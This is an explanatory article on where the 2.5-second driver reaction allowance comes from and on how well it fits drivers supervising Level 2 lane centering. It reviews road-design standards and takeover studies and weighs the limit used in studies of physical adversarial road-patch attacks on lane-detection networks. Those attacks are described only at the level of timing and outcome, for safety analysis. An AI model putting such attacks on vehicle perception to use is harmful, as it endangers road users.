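# The 2.5-second driver reaction allowance in partially automated driving, and how the timing of attacks on lane centering compares with it

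## What the driver is for when the car steers itself

In partial automation, the car both steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. Ford sells it as BlueCruise and Tesla as Autopilot. It is safe only if the driver can spot a failure and correct it in time. Safety engineers and security researchers often assume that a driver needs about 2.5 seconds to respond, a fixed period called a reaction allowance.

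The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, a society of vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Partial automation is Level 2. According to a chart in the society's magazine, SAE Update (2022), anyone using Level 2 features is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on the SAE levels, gives the same rule.

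At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task under certain conditions. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes the human's role as staying prepared to step in when the system issues a takeover request. Until then, a Level 3 driver, unlike a Level 2 driver, may stop monitoring the road.

### Lane centering in three steps

In partially automated driving, the lane-centering system does the steering. It detects the lane and steers continuously to keep the car in the middle. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, distinguishes lane centering from two related systems. Lane departure warning only alerts the driver, and lane keeping assist steers only when the car gets close to a line.

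*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) divides a typical lane-centering system into lane detection, lateral control and vehicle actuation. For lane detection, a forward-facing camera photographs the road and a neural network picks out the lane lines in the picture. In slow or heavy traffic, some systems track the car ahead as well as the lines, or instead of them.

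In lateral control, the software chooses a path through the lane and a steering angle to follow it. The path usually runs down the middle, though on a bend it may run closer to the inside marking. The software compares the car's position and heading with the path and calculates the steering angle needed to correct any difference.

Actuation turns the result into movement. In most cars the lane-centering computer sends a torque command to the power steering, which combines it with the driver's own steering. Designers may cap the torque (Becker and colleagues give three newton-metres in either direction as an example) so that the driver can always overpower the system, but the cap also limits how sharp a bend the car can follow.

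The three steps then start again with a new picture, taken from wherever the last steering command has put the car, so an error in one round changes what the camera captures in the next. Sato and Chen therefore judge a lane detector by the lateral deviation (the car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane) it produces over consecutive frames. Detected lines that are slightly displaced but still parallel to the real ones hardly matter by that measure, because the car can still hold its lane. It matters much more if the detector misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the left line of the next lane over. The later steps can then mistake the far line for the near one and move the car left, even though nothing in the path calculation or the steering motor has broken.

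Becker and colleagues distinguish two broad hazards in which a failing system lets or makes the car leave its lane. The system can steer too little, so that the car runs straight on where the road bends and leaves the lane at a rate that depends heavily on the shape of the road. It can also steer too much and drive the car out of the lane.

### The driver as the fallback

At Level 2, the driver is the safeguard against both hazards. If a lane-centering computer loses power without warning, Becker and colleagues write, the driver is expected to resume steering with no transition period. The same expectation appears in the documentation of openpilot, an open-source lane-centering and cruise-control system from the company comma.ai. Under its *Safety* page, the driver must be alert and able to retake control immediately, and the car must never change its path too quickly for the driver to react.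 To enforce the second requirement, comma.ai limits the actuators. The company's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states, "You must never rely on your car to take or maintain an action." According to the post, none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. The lane detector can therefore be wrong without breaching the safety model, which leaves the driver responsible for correcting the error.

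ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics, formalizes this reasoning. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how controllable it is, meaning whether the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. Together these give an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering. Becker and colleagues graded Level 2 lane centering for a driver who stays engaged and for one who has foreseeably disengaged. They rated too little steering B with the engaged driver and D with the disengaged one. They rated too much steering, which they assessed without assuming any torque cap, D in both cases, so the driver's attention lowered the level only for too little steering.

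They graded it twice because they doubted the premise. Reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems had accumulated, and estimates of how quickly drivers recover varied widely. In one study, disengaged drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a lane-departure alert, while others suggested that drivers took something like 10 seconds to return their attention to the road.

Koopman also argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely makes mistakes, and that they get worse as it improves. A driver whose car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs is unlikely to be ready to brake at the thousandth. Koopman concludes that a sudden swerve no ordinary driver could correct in time is a design defect, and that the manufacturer cannot blame the driver for failing to supervise.

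*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Ford Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour. The cars' data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact, so the driver did not act as a fallback in either case. These were failures to stop for an obstacle and had nothing to do with lane position, but the driver had the same role of supervising the system and intervening when needed.

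### Failures with and without an alert

The difficulty of the driver's job depends a good deal on whether the car warns of a failure. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the system detects that it is near its limits and issues a takeover request, an alert asking the driver to resume control. In the second, called a silent failure, the system has malfunctioned or reached a limit that its own checks do not cover, so no alert comes and the driver must notice the problem unaided. One of the paper's examples is a car that fails to sense one edge of its lane and follows some other marking in the road. At the time, there was considerable research on takeover requests but only a handful of experiments on steering after a silent failure.

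Level 2 does not require an alert, and recent evidence suggests that drivers should not count on one. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested two production Level 2 cars in bends on a closed track at 60 to 120 km/h. Both cars drifted out of the lane in at least one test, and neither issued a takeover prompt. Their lane-departure warnings came 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before the car crossed the line, and their lane-keeping functions switched off at the same moment as the warning.

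The dashboard may not help either. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, compared the lane-detection status that 13 production models showed their drivers with the confidence of a separate camera system viewing the same road. In half of the episodes in which that camera's confidence stayed low for two seconds or more, the car's display never showed the lane as undetected. The share was 50% for Toyota and Lexus, 54% for Hyundai and 10% for the one Honda model. The recordings came from a collection of difficult driving, so the rates would not apply to an ordinary commute, and a second camera's low confidence does not prove that the car's own system had lost the lane. For most of the time that the display showed a detected lane while the other camera's confidence was low, the driver was already steering, usually through a sharp turn. But for about 48 seconds in each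 hour of this driving, the driver was leaving the steering to the car during such a mismatch. Over the three seconds that followed, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than when display and camera agreed.

### From the first drift to a steady car

A driver's intervention happens in stages. First, the car begins to move sideways, or the wheel turns when it should not. The driver notices, decides that this is a fault that calls for steering or braking, and moves their hands to the wheel if they were not already there. The driver then steers, and finally the car stops drifting.

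The last stage also takes time, because a car that has begun to leave its lane is pointing slightly outward and keeps moving towards the line until the driver has turned it parallel to the lane again. Response time runs from a stated starting event, such as the first sideways movement, to the driver's first steering or braking input. Recovery time runs from that input until the sideways movement stops. A short response does not guarantee a short or clean recovery. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites studies in which fast first inputs went with poorer control of the car.

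Researchers start and end their measurements at different stages of a takeover, and they do not agree on names for the intervals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found the same interval called "takeover time" in one paper and "takeover reaction time" in another. Li and colleagues use "takeover time" in two senses in one article, first for the time between the request and the driver regaining control, and later for the time between the driver's takeover and the collision.

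| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time (ISO 21959, cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*) | Takeover request | Start of manual driving |
| Perception-response time (Koopman) | The driver could first perceive the situation | Start of the driver's action |
| Reaction time to a silent failure (Mole and colleagues) | Onset of the steering fault | Driver pulls a paddle behind the wheel |
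| Takeover reaction time (Li and colleagues) | Warning from the car | Test driver takes over |

None of these measures continues until the car is steady again. The ISO measure also doesn't work for silent failures, because it starts at the takeover request and a silent failure doesn't produce one.

Li and colleagues reconstructed a crash that shows how much the driver's measured response time depends on when timing starts. In October 2022, a car under Level 2 control took a curved motorway exit at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its steering control switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before impact. At 1.75 seconds before impact, the rest of the automation was also off and the car was leaving its lane. The driver braked and steered at 0.75 seconds, and the car hit the guardrail at 87 km/h. The driver's response took 1.65 seconds from the loss of steering control, one second from the lane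 departure, and longer than either from the point at which the car should have slowed for the exit. The driver crashed even though the first two times are well within a 2.5-second allowance.

### Time to lane crossing

Whether a response is quick enough depends on the time available. For a drifting car, the usual measure is the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car will take to reach the lane boundary if nobody corrects its course.

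A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres of room on either side. If it starts to drift left at a steady 0.3 metres per second, the time to lane crossing is three seconds. A driver whose first input comes after 2.5 seconds has half a second and 15 centimetres left to stop the drift. If the car drifts twice as fast, the time to lane crossing is 1.5 seconds, and the same driver first turns the wheel one second after the car has reached the line.

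Mole and colleagues calculate the time left at takeover by subtracting the driver's reaction time from the time to lane crossing at the moment of failure. They argue that reaction time alone cannot show whether the outcome was safe, because that also depends on the car's speed and heading and on the width of the road. The time available also depends on how lane crossing is defined. They treated the car as a single point, which is roughly equivalent to counting a crossing only once half the car is over the line. In the example above, that would double the available time from three seconds to six without changing the danger. Whether and when crossing the line causes harm depends on what is beyond it, which may be an empty shoulder or an oncoming lorry. In the guardrail crash, 1.75 seconds passed between lane departure and impact.

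The 2.5-second figure belongs to the driver's side of this subtraction. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of attacks on lane centering, derived it from a driver handbook's perception and reaction times for braking, applied it to taking over the wheel, and used it as the time within which an attack had to succeed. It remains unclear whether the driver can complete every stage, including recovery, before harm occurs, and how much a single figure of 2.5 seconds helps answer that.

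## Where the 2.5 seconds come from

The 2.5-second figure has two origins. US road design allows drivers 2.5 seconds to start braking for an obstacle, which engineers chose to cover most drivers, including slow ones. *Dirty Road Can Attack* takes the same number from a driver handbook, but as the average driver's reaction time when braking.

### A formula for stopping in time

A driver who comes over the crest of a hill and finds something lying in the lane can stop short of it only if the road was visible far enough ahead. Engineers call the distance this takes the stopping sight distance. US designers calculate it with a formula from AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019), a manual widely known as the Green Book. AASHTO is the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials. The formula is

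d = vt + v²/(2a)

where d is the distance, v the car's speed, t the driver's brake reaction time and a the rate at which the car slows down. The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver touches the brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The Green Book sets t at 2.5 seconds and a at 3.4 metres per second squared. The clock for t starts when the object comes into view and stops when the driver begins to respond, as the National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a guide for traffic safety engineers, explains.

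At 65 mph (29.06 metres per second), the car travels 29.06 × 2.5 ≈ 73 metres before the brakes go on. Braking at 3.4 m/s² then takes another 29.06² ÷ (2 × 3.4) ≈ 124 metres. The total stopping distance is about 197 metres, or 645 feet in the US tables, and the 2.5-second allowance accounts for more than a third of it.

A driver who takes longer than 2.5 seconds to react may still avoid a crash, because in road design the reaction time and the braking rate used to calculate stopping distance are both cautious. According to the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), drivers who meet an unexpected obstacle on a surface with good grip slow down at 5.4 metres per second squared on average, much harder than the formula assumes. At that rate, a car doing 65 mph stops in 78 metres, so its driver could wait about 4.1 seconds before braking and still stop within the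 197 metres.

### The tests behind the road-design value

The usual justification for the value is a Swedish field study by Johansson and Rumar (1971). In *Reaktionstid*, a review for a Nordic road design project, Herrstedt (2012) reports that AASHTO chose 2.5 seconds because 85 to 90% of drivers facing unexpected events in that study had responded by then. Johansson and Rumar also found that the average reaction time was 35% longer when the event came as a surprise, so designers cannot simply use times from drivers who are waiting for a signal.

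From the start, AASHTO intended the allowance to cover slow drivers. University course notes that reproduce part of AASHTO (1994), an earlier edition of the manual, describe the supporting studies as attempts to find a reasonable brake reaction time "for a below average driver".

Later researchers mostly tested whether the existing value was long enough. One of the more elaborate tests was the Federal Highway Administration's *Older Driver Perception-Reaction Time for Intersection Sight Distance and Object Detection*, from the early 1990s, prompted by concern that 2.5 seconds might be too short for older people. The participants drove their own cars and believed they were there to judge the quality of the road. As they drove at about 40 mph on a finished stretch of highway without other traffic, a large yellow crash barrel rolled out from behind some brush about 61 metres ahead, which was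 3.4 seconds away at that speed. Chains held the barrel back at the shoulder, but the drivers did not know that.

Equipment faults, bad weather and other problems made more than half of the 253 trials unusable. In the remaining 116, 59 drivers braked, and the researchers could time 56 of them. Their mean reaction time was 1.51 seconds, and the 85th percentile was 1.91. The two slowest drivers took 2.54 and 2.39 seconds. Drivers over 65 were no slower than those between 20 and 40 at either the median or the 85th percentile, and the researchers recommended keeping the 2.5-second value. The result is reassuring about drivers who brake, but the percentiles exclude everyone who did not, including 15 people who showed no visible response to the barrel.

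*Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports shorter times from four further braking studies. The mean response to an unexpected object was about 1.1 seconds, and the 95th percentile was 2.0 seconds. It too concludes that 2.5 seconds covers most drivers.

An obvious weakness of tests like these is that participants know someone is observing them. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) reviewed the US design values using recordings of everyday driving. The recordings come from a study that put recording equipment in the cars of more than 3,400 volunteers and captured thousands of crashes and near-crashes. In these events, the mean reaction time was 1.3 seconds and the 90th percentile was 2.2 seconds.

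The average was therefore close to what the road tests had found, but the individual times varied far more. Their standard deviation was about 0.93 seconds, compared with 0.20 in the main road tests of the 1990s. Some of the extra variation comes from distraction. Drivers who were busy with something else, such as a phone, averaged 1.33 seconds, while the others averaged 1.12.

Savolainen and colleagues also collected results from earlier studies. The table lists some of the braking times for drivers who did not expect to have to brake.

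| Situation | Mean | 85th percentile | 95th percentile | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected signals in traffic, three studies of 1982–1985 | 1.21–1.30 s | 1.78–1.90 s | 2.35–2.50 s | Savolainen and colleagues |
| Crash barrel rolling towards the road | 1.51 s | 1.91 s | 2.20 s | Savolainen and colleagues |
| Unexpected object, road tests | about 1.1 s | not given | 2.0 s | *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* |
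| 159 unexpected hazards in everyday driving, study of 2020 | 1.51 s | 2.61 s | 8.44 s | Savolainen and colleagues |

In the recordings in the bottom row, more than 15% of the responses took longer than 2.5 seconds, and one in twenty took longer than eight seconds. A measured reaction time depends partly on how urgent the situation looked, so these slow responses were not all failures to react. Herrstedt points out that drivers who can see that they have plenty of time tend to use it, and only those who notice a danger at the last moment respond as fast as they can.

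### A choice about whom to cover

No experiment can settle what t should be, because someone has to decide how many slow drivers the road should accommodate. Herrstedt describes the values in the Nordic standards as national political choices. Norway and Germany use 2.0 seconds throughout. Denmark generally uses 2.0 but allows 4.0 at rural junctions and roundabouts. Sweden and Finland also start from 2.0 but accept 1.5 or less on some urban roads. The US value of 2.5 seconds is half a second longer than Norway's, but American drivers are presumably no slower to react. The authorities differ in how much margin they want to build, and adding margin is expensive where it requires flattening a hill.

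The US value may also change soon. *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance* (Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the current reaction time and braking rate as conservative values based on data from the late 1990s. The 2.5-second figure is older than that data, since the barrel experiment was already testing it. Savolainen and colleagues recommend cutting t to 2.2 seconds, the 90th percentile of reaction times in the recorded crashes and near-crashes. They would also raise the assumed braking rate on fast roads from 3.4 to 3.6 metres per second squared. Together, the changes would shorten the design distance at 65 mph from 645 to 600 feet.

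They calculated from the recorded reaction times and braking rates that only about 3% of drivers would need more than the 645 feet that the present values allow for stopping from 65 mph. The share is small because few drivers both react slowly and brake gently.

### Where road designers use a longer time

According to AASHTO's Green Book, the stopping distance is usually enough for "reasonably competent and alert drivers to come to a hurried stop under ordinary circumstances". AASHTO recommends a longer distance, called the decision sight distance, where drivers have to make complicated decisions or where the information they need is hard to pick out.

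For a change of speed, path or direction, AASHTO allows a total of 10.2 to 11.2 seconds on a rural road, 12.1 to 12.9 on a suburban road and 14.0 to 14.5 on an urban one. The manoeuvre itself takes 3.5 to 4.5 seconds of each total. The rest, well over 2.5 seconds, is for noticing, understanding and deciding. At 65 mph on a rural road, this gives a sight distance of 1,050 feet, compared with 645 feet for a stop.

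These allowances apply no better than 2.5 seconds does to a failing lane-centering system. AASHTO intends them for a driver who approaches a toll plaza or a disappearing lane, reads the signs, finds a gap in traffic and moves over. Steering back into one's own lane is much simpler. Road designers use 2.5 seconds for one task, an emergency stop by someone who is paying attention. The longer allowances for other tasks show that it is not their general estimate of how long drivers take to respond.

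Even for that task, the 2.5-second figure holds only in reasonable conditions. The National Academies warn in their guidelines against treating it as a "fixed human attribute". They put the time at 1.6 seconds when an obstacle is clearly visible and directly ahead, and at five seconds or more when visibility is poor, as with an unlit object at night. The range between drivers is similarly wide. According to teaching material from the University of Idaho, an alert driver may brake in under a second, while others may need up to 3.5 seconds.

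### The route into attack research

Security studies of lane centering have to state how long a driver takes to respond, because an attack is of little interest if the driver has time to correct it. Any attentive driver would correct an attack that took half a minute to push the car out of its lane.

The earliest version of the road-patch work set the limit at 2.3 seconds. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), a short preliminary paper, calls this the "average driver reaction time" and cites a 2000 study by McGehee, Mazzae and Baldwin. That study compared drivers' reaction times in a simulator and on a test track in a crash-avoidance experiment. The 2.3-second figure was therefore at least based on an experiment, but the paper does not discuss whether reaction times from crash avoidance apply to someone supervising an automated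 car.

In the full paper, *Dirty Road Can Attack*, both the number and its source changed. An appendix explains that the limit now comes from official driving guidance, mainly section 2.6.1 of California's handbook for commercial drivers. The handbook gives an average perception time of 1.75 seconds and an average reaction time of 0.75 to 1 second, which add up to 2.5 to 2.75 seconds. The appendix also lists two British documents, the Highway Code and a code of practice for police enforcement technology, and says that both use three seconds. The US National Safety Council, a non-profit, also uses three seconds to calculate the space to leave between vehicles. The researchers took the smallest of these figures, 2.5 seconds, to avoid overstating how well their attack worked.

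At least one of the three-second figures is a recommended gap between vehicles, which has to allow for more than the driver's reaction time. *Crash Avoidance* (2025), a driving guide for California police officers, recommends a gap of at least three seconds but puts the average driver's perception and reaction time at 1.5 seconds.

### What the handbook is based on

In the 2019–2021 edition, which the California Highway Patrol has on its website, perception time runs from when "your eyes see a hazard until your brain recognizes it". It averages 1¾ seconds for an alert driver. Reaction time runs from then until the driver hits the brakes, and averages ¾ to 1 second. Both figures apply in ideal conditions.

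The handbook converts the times into distances for a vehicle travelling at 55 mph: 142 feet for perception, 61 for reaction and 216 for braking, or 419 feet in total. The 61 feet correspond to a reaction time of ¾ of a second, the lower end of the range. Perception and reaction together therefore take 2.5 seconds in this example, the same allowance that *Dirty Road Can Attack* adopted.

The passage cites no study for any of this, which is not surprising in a book that, according to the California DMV's introduction, is meant to inform people taking a commercial driving test. The figures do not seem to come from Californian drivers in particular. *Controlling Speed*, part of the Georgia Department of Driver Services' commercial driving manual, gives the same times and distances in nearly the same sentences, also without a source. The two states evidently drew on a common text.

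Whoever wrote that text may have started from the road designers' 2.5 seconds and divided it into perception and reaction. The totals match exactly, and dividing up a known total would explain why the perception time is so long. But neither manual confirms this, and the match may be a coincidence. Either way, the text gives no measurement to support the sum, and a reader cannot check which drivers "average" refers to.

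Another official document, the California Highway Patrol's *Crash Avoidance* (2025), gives a much lower average of 1.5 seconds, with 0.75 seconds to perceive a problem and 0.75 to react. It also names no source, but its total is much closer to the means in the braking studies. If *Dirty Road Can Attack* had picked the smallest official figure from a longer list, its limit could have been one second shorter.

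### The same number as an average and as a high percentile

Measurements do not support calling 2.5 seconds the average time drivers take to brake. Among the studies of surprised drivers that Savolainen and colleagues list, the means range from 0.96 to 2.11 seconds, and the highest is for distracted drivers. In most of the studies that report percentiles, about 5% of drivers or fewer took longer than 2.5 seconds, whereas roughly half would have if that were the typical time.

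Assuming a slow driver makes a road safer, because the designer then leaves enough time to react. The same assumption makes an attack look more effective, because the attack has to finish before the driver responds. If 2.5 seconds were the average reaction time, an attack that takes 2.4 seconds would succeed before about half of all drivers responded. But if drivers took back the steering as quickly as they brake in the road tests, the great majority would act before the attack succeeded.

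The choice of average makes little difference for the road-patch attack, which succeeded in under one second on average, faster than any of the mean reaction times above. It matters more for slower attacks, and for studies that use the 2.5-second limit because an earlier study did. An attack that takes two seconds counts as a success only if the average driver really is as slow as the handbook implies.

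### From the brake pedal to the steering wheel

All of these figures are for braking, as the appendix to *Dirty Road Can Attack* acknowledges, but it applies them to steering by analogy. In ordinary driving, a person steers actively, making constant small corrections, but brakes passively, moving a foot to the pedal only when needed. When a lane-centering system is steering, the driver no longer controls the wheel, so steering becomes passive too. Taking over the wheel should then take about as long as moving to the brake.

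A driver who has been steering continuously can correct a small error almost without thinking, but a supervising driver cannot be expected to react as quickly. Like an ordinary driver who has to brake, the supervising driver must notice that something has changed, decide to act, and start a new movement.

The movement, however, takes up a small part of the 2.5 seconds. Herrstedt cites an experiment in which moving the foot from the accelerator to the brake took between 0.15 and 0.25 seconds. Most of the allowance is for seeing and understanding the hazard, and the handbook assigns 1.75 seconds to perception alone. The analogy explains why the hands might be as unready as the foot, but not why a driver should recognize a steering fault in the same time as an object in the road.

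A supervising driver's reaction time probably differs from an ordinary driver's, but it could be longer or shorter. In the handbook, reaction time starts when the driver sees a hazard. In a silent failure, the only unusual thing to see at first may be a car slightly off its line, which should make recognition slower. But a driver whose hands are resting on the wheel may feel it turn before the car has moved far, and doesn't have to reach for it. The comparison also leaves out that the ordinary driver is already steering before the brake is needed, and has to watch the road to do so. The supervising driver isn't steering and can more easily stop paying attention.

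In the Federal Highway Administration's barrel experiment, 79% of the drivers changed course at least slightly, 51% braked, and 36% steered without braking. The researchers graded the swerves by eye from video and did not time them, so the experiment that supports 2.5 seconds for braking provides no reaction time for steering. Any steering times would also have come from participants who were driving for themselves and already had control of the steering.

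*Dirty Road Can Attack* also supports its 2.5-second limit with an argument that does not need the analogy to be exact. Drivers come to rely on automation, so someone supervising a lane-centering system is likely to take much longer than 2.5 seconds to react. The appendix cites a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers did not react in time to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system failed. It also mentions reports of Tesla drivers falling asleep at high speed. On this view, 2.5 seconds is a conservative estimate, and the attack's measured success is a lower bound on its success on a real road.

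The simulator result shows that some supervising drivers react very slowly, but it does not establish an average reaction time. The other 60% avoided the crash, but the result as cited does not include how quickly they responded. Cases of sleeping drivers are even weaker evidence of a typical reaction time, and they fit poorly with the paper's premise of a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over at any moment.

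The argument could still be right. Drivers brake in well under 2.5 seconds on average when driving manually, so the limit is conservative for an attack study only if supervising an automated car adds a second or more to the typical response. Testing this requires experiments in which the car is steering and then, without warning, stops steering properly.

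## How quickly drivers take back the steering in tests

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a BMW experiment of this kind on a public highway in Phoenix, Arizona. Twenty people drove at about 65 to 70 mph while the car steered, and they were free to take their hands off the wheel. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat made the car drift towards the right-hand shoulder twice for each participant. The first drift came with an urgent takeover request, and the second came without any warning.

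The researchers used video to time each response, in steps of 17 milliseconds, from when the car began to move sideways to the driver's first steering input. Two drivers' videos were missing, which left 18 drivers for the analysis. Their response times ranged from 0.417 to 1.435 seconds, so even the slowest was more than a second shorter than a 2.5-second allowance. Drivers were significantly faster when the car warned them. People who used partial automation several times a month were no faster than people who had never used it.

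Nobody lost control of the car, and the safety driver never had to act before the participant did. The safety driver sometimes helped steady the car afterwards, partly because some participants steered very hard. Several cars crossed the lane line with one wheel, even though all the drivers had responded in under 1.5 seconds. Witt and colleagues suggest the drivers may have felt little urgency because there was plenty of room between the lane and the barrier. In a follow-up study, the safety driver triggered drifts when the car was close to another object, and drivers responded significantly faster.

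### What BMW's result covers

The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive. If a participant looked away for three to five seconds, the car issued a reminder, and the safety driver did not start a drift while a reminder was active. The study therefore measures how quickly people respond when they are already watching the road, but not how often drivers are watching it.

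Every participant had two drifts on the same drive, first one with a warning and then the silent failure. Practice on the first drift probably made them quicker on the second, in which case the study understates how much slower drivers are without a warning. But the first drift may also have taught them to expect a warning, which would have made them slower to act when none came. The study cannot separate these effects because no participant had the silent failure first.

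Eighteen drivers is also a small sample for estimating what share of people react slowly. None took longer than 2.5 seconds, but at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 15% of similar drivers could still do so. Witt and colleagues knew of no earlier study of steering failures at Level 2 in real traffic. Schneider and colleagues (2022) had tested drifts with drivers' hands off the wheel, but on a test track.

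In interviews after the drive, eight of the 18 participants said that the system, not the driver, was responsible for driving. Seven of the eight were new to partial automation. Yet all eight had grabbed the wheel and steered back, so misunderstanding their role did not stop them from responding to a sudden drift while they were watching the road.

### Drivers who watched and did not respond

Drivers who are watching the road do not always respond. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) covers three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reviewed the videos of 76 of these drivers to see when each reacted.

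The participants followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat controlled their car, which seemed to drive itself very reliably. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The participants' car neither braked nor warned them. Before the drive, the researchers had told participants that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that they should intervene whenever necessary.

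Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle. All but one of the drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never started to steer.

The obstacle came into view briefly about 11 seconds before the car reached it, and it was fully visible again for roughly the last 2.5 seconds. A driver who needed all of those 2.5 seconds to respond would have reached the obstacle before starting to steer, but the median driver was quicker. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers who reported little trust in the automation steered a median of 1.91 seconds before reaching the obstacle, roughly 0.6 seconds after it came fully into view. For drivers who reported high trust, the median was 1.10 seconds before reaching it, roughly 1.4 seconds after it came fully into view.

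All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group, and almost all said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that such drivers let an obstacle loom larger before they intervene because they are waiting for the automation to deal with it. However, the drivers rated their trust only after the event, so crashing or avoiding a crash may have influenced their answers.

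Drivers might hesitate in the same way when a car drifts if they expect the lane centering to correct itself. The experiment did not test this, and drivers may find it easier to recognize that the car is leaving its lane than that it has failed to detect a garbage bag. BMW's participants all responded to their drifts, but they had spent much less time with the automation before the first one. Long delays also occur outside the Swedish test track, since many drivers in the Autopilot simulator study that *Dirty Road Can Attack* cites failed to react in time.

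### Hands on and off the wheel

The time it takes to reach for the wheel seems to be a small part of the response. BMW's drivers started steering almost as soon as their hands touched it. On the Swedish track, 30 participants had to keep their hands on the wheel and another 30 did not have to. The hands-on group started to steer at a median of 1.31 seconds before the obstacle and the other group at 1.58 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Having a hand on the wheel does not make the response faster if the driver has not understood that the car needs help.

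A steering fault is different because the driver can feel it. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* (Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues, 2021) tested 61 people on a closed track at up to 110 km/h, in a Jeep Cherokee modified to imitate hands-free steering. The researchers applied a sudden, unwanted torque to the steering and examined whether drivers could control the car and recover. Whether drivers had their hands on the wheel made a significant difference.

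With at least one hand on the wheel, drivers of the Jeep could cope with torques of up to 1.7 newton-metres that built up at 5 newton-metres per second, reaching full strength in about a third of a second. Becker and colleagues' example of a torque cap was considerably higher, at 3 newton-metres. The Jeep's figures do not transfer directly to other cars, but they do not show that a driver could control a fault at that cap.

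A broader comparison, *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), found less of a disadvantage in hands-free driving. The engineering company fka in Aachen conducted it for the German car industry association VDA, combining a field test in the Munich area with four controlled simulator studies. Drivers of hands-free systems were not systematically slower or less successful when they had to intervene, and both hands-free and hands-on drivers could control the simulated lane drifts.

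But the hands-free systems monitored where the driver was looking, while the hands-on systems monitored whether the driver was holding the wheel. Drivers using the hands-on systems also sometimes let go. fka concludes that monitoring drivers' gaze kept them involved enough to offset the physical disadvantage of having their hands off the wheel. The result does not show that hands-free drivers would do equally well without that monitoring. fka also advises caution about applying the result to sudden steering events, and Garbacik and colleagues found that hand position mattered in faults of that kind.

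In earlier experiments by Josten (2021), which fka cites, hands-free drivers without gaze monitoring turned the wheel further when they reacted to a sudden takeover request. Turning it too far can make the recovery after that first response longer or less stable.

Requiring hands on the wheel may help some drivers handle a silent lane drift. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to put their hands on the wheel. These drivers handled a later drift more successfully. The requirement may have worked by regaining their attention, by putting their hands in position, or both.

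### The average behind takeover times

Most research on how fast drivers resume control comes from simulators. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. They measured the time from the takeover request, or from the event that required the driver to act if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

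The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, close to the 2.5-second allowance. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from 520 averages, one for each group of drivers in each experimental condition, and weighted them equally regardless of the number of participants. These group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied more widely. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

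Drivers tend to take back control more slowly when a test gives them more time, so the slowest drivers may have been able to act sooner. Across all the studies, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took almost 20 seconds to resume control. The average from such an experiment does not show how much time drivers need.

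Reaction time also depended heavily on what drivers were doing. Drivers took an average of 3.61 seconds when holding a device such as a phone or tablet, and 2.54 seconds when not holding one. In experiments that compared the two directly, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds. A visual task that left the hands free added only about 0.3 seconds. In a few studies, drivers with their eyes closed took about 1.2 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do.

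In the meta-analysis, drivers took over about a second faster on average when they had done it before. BMW's silent drift always came second, so practice may have shortened drivers' times there too. If it helped them as much, their times for a first, unexpected silent failure would have been closer to 2.5 seconds. The benefit was probably smaller, though, because BMW's drifts were much more urgent than many of the situations in the meta-analysis.

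#### Level 2 and silent failures

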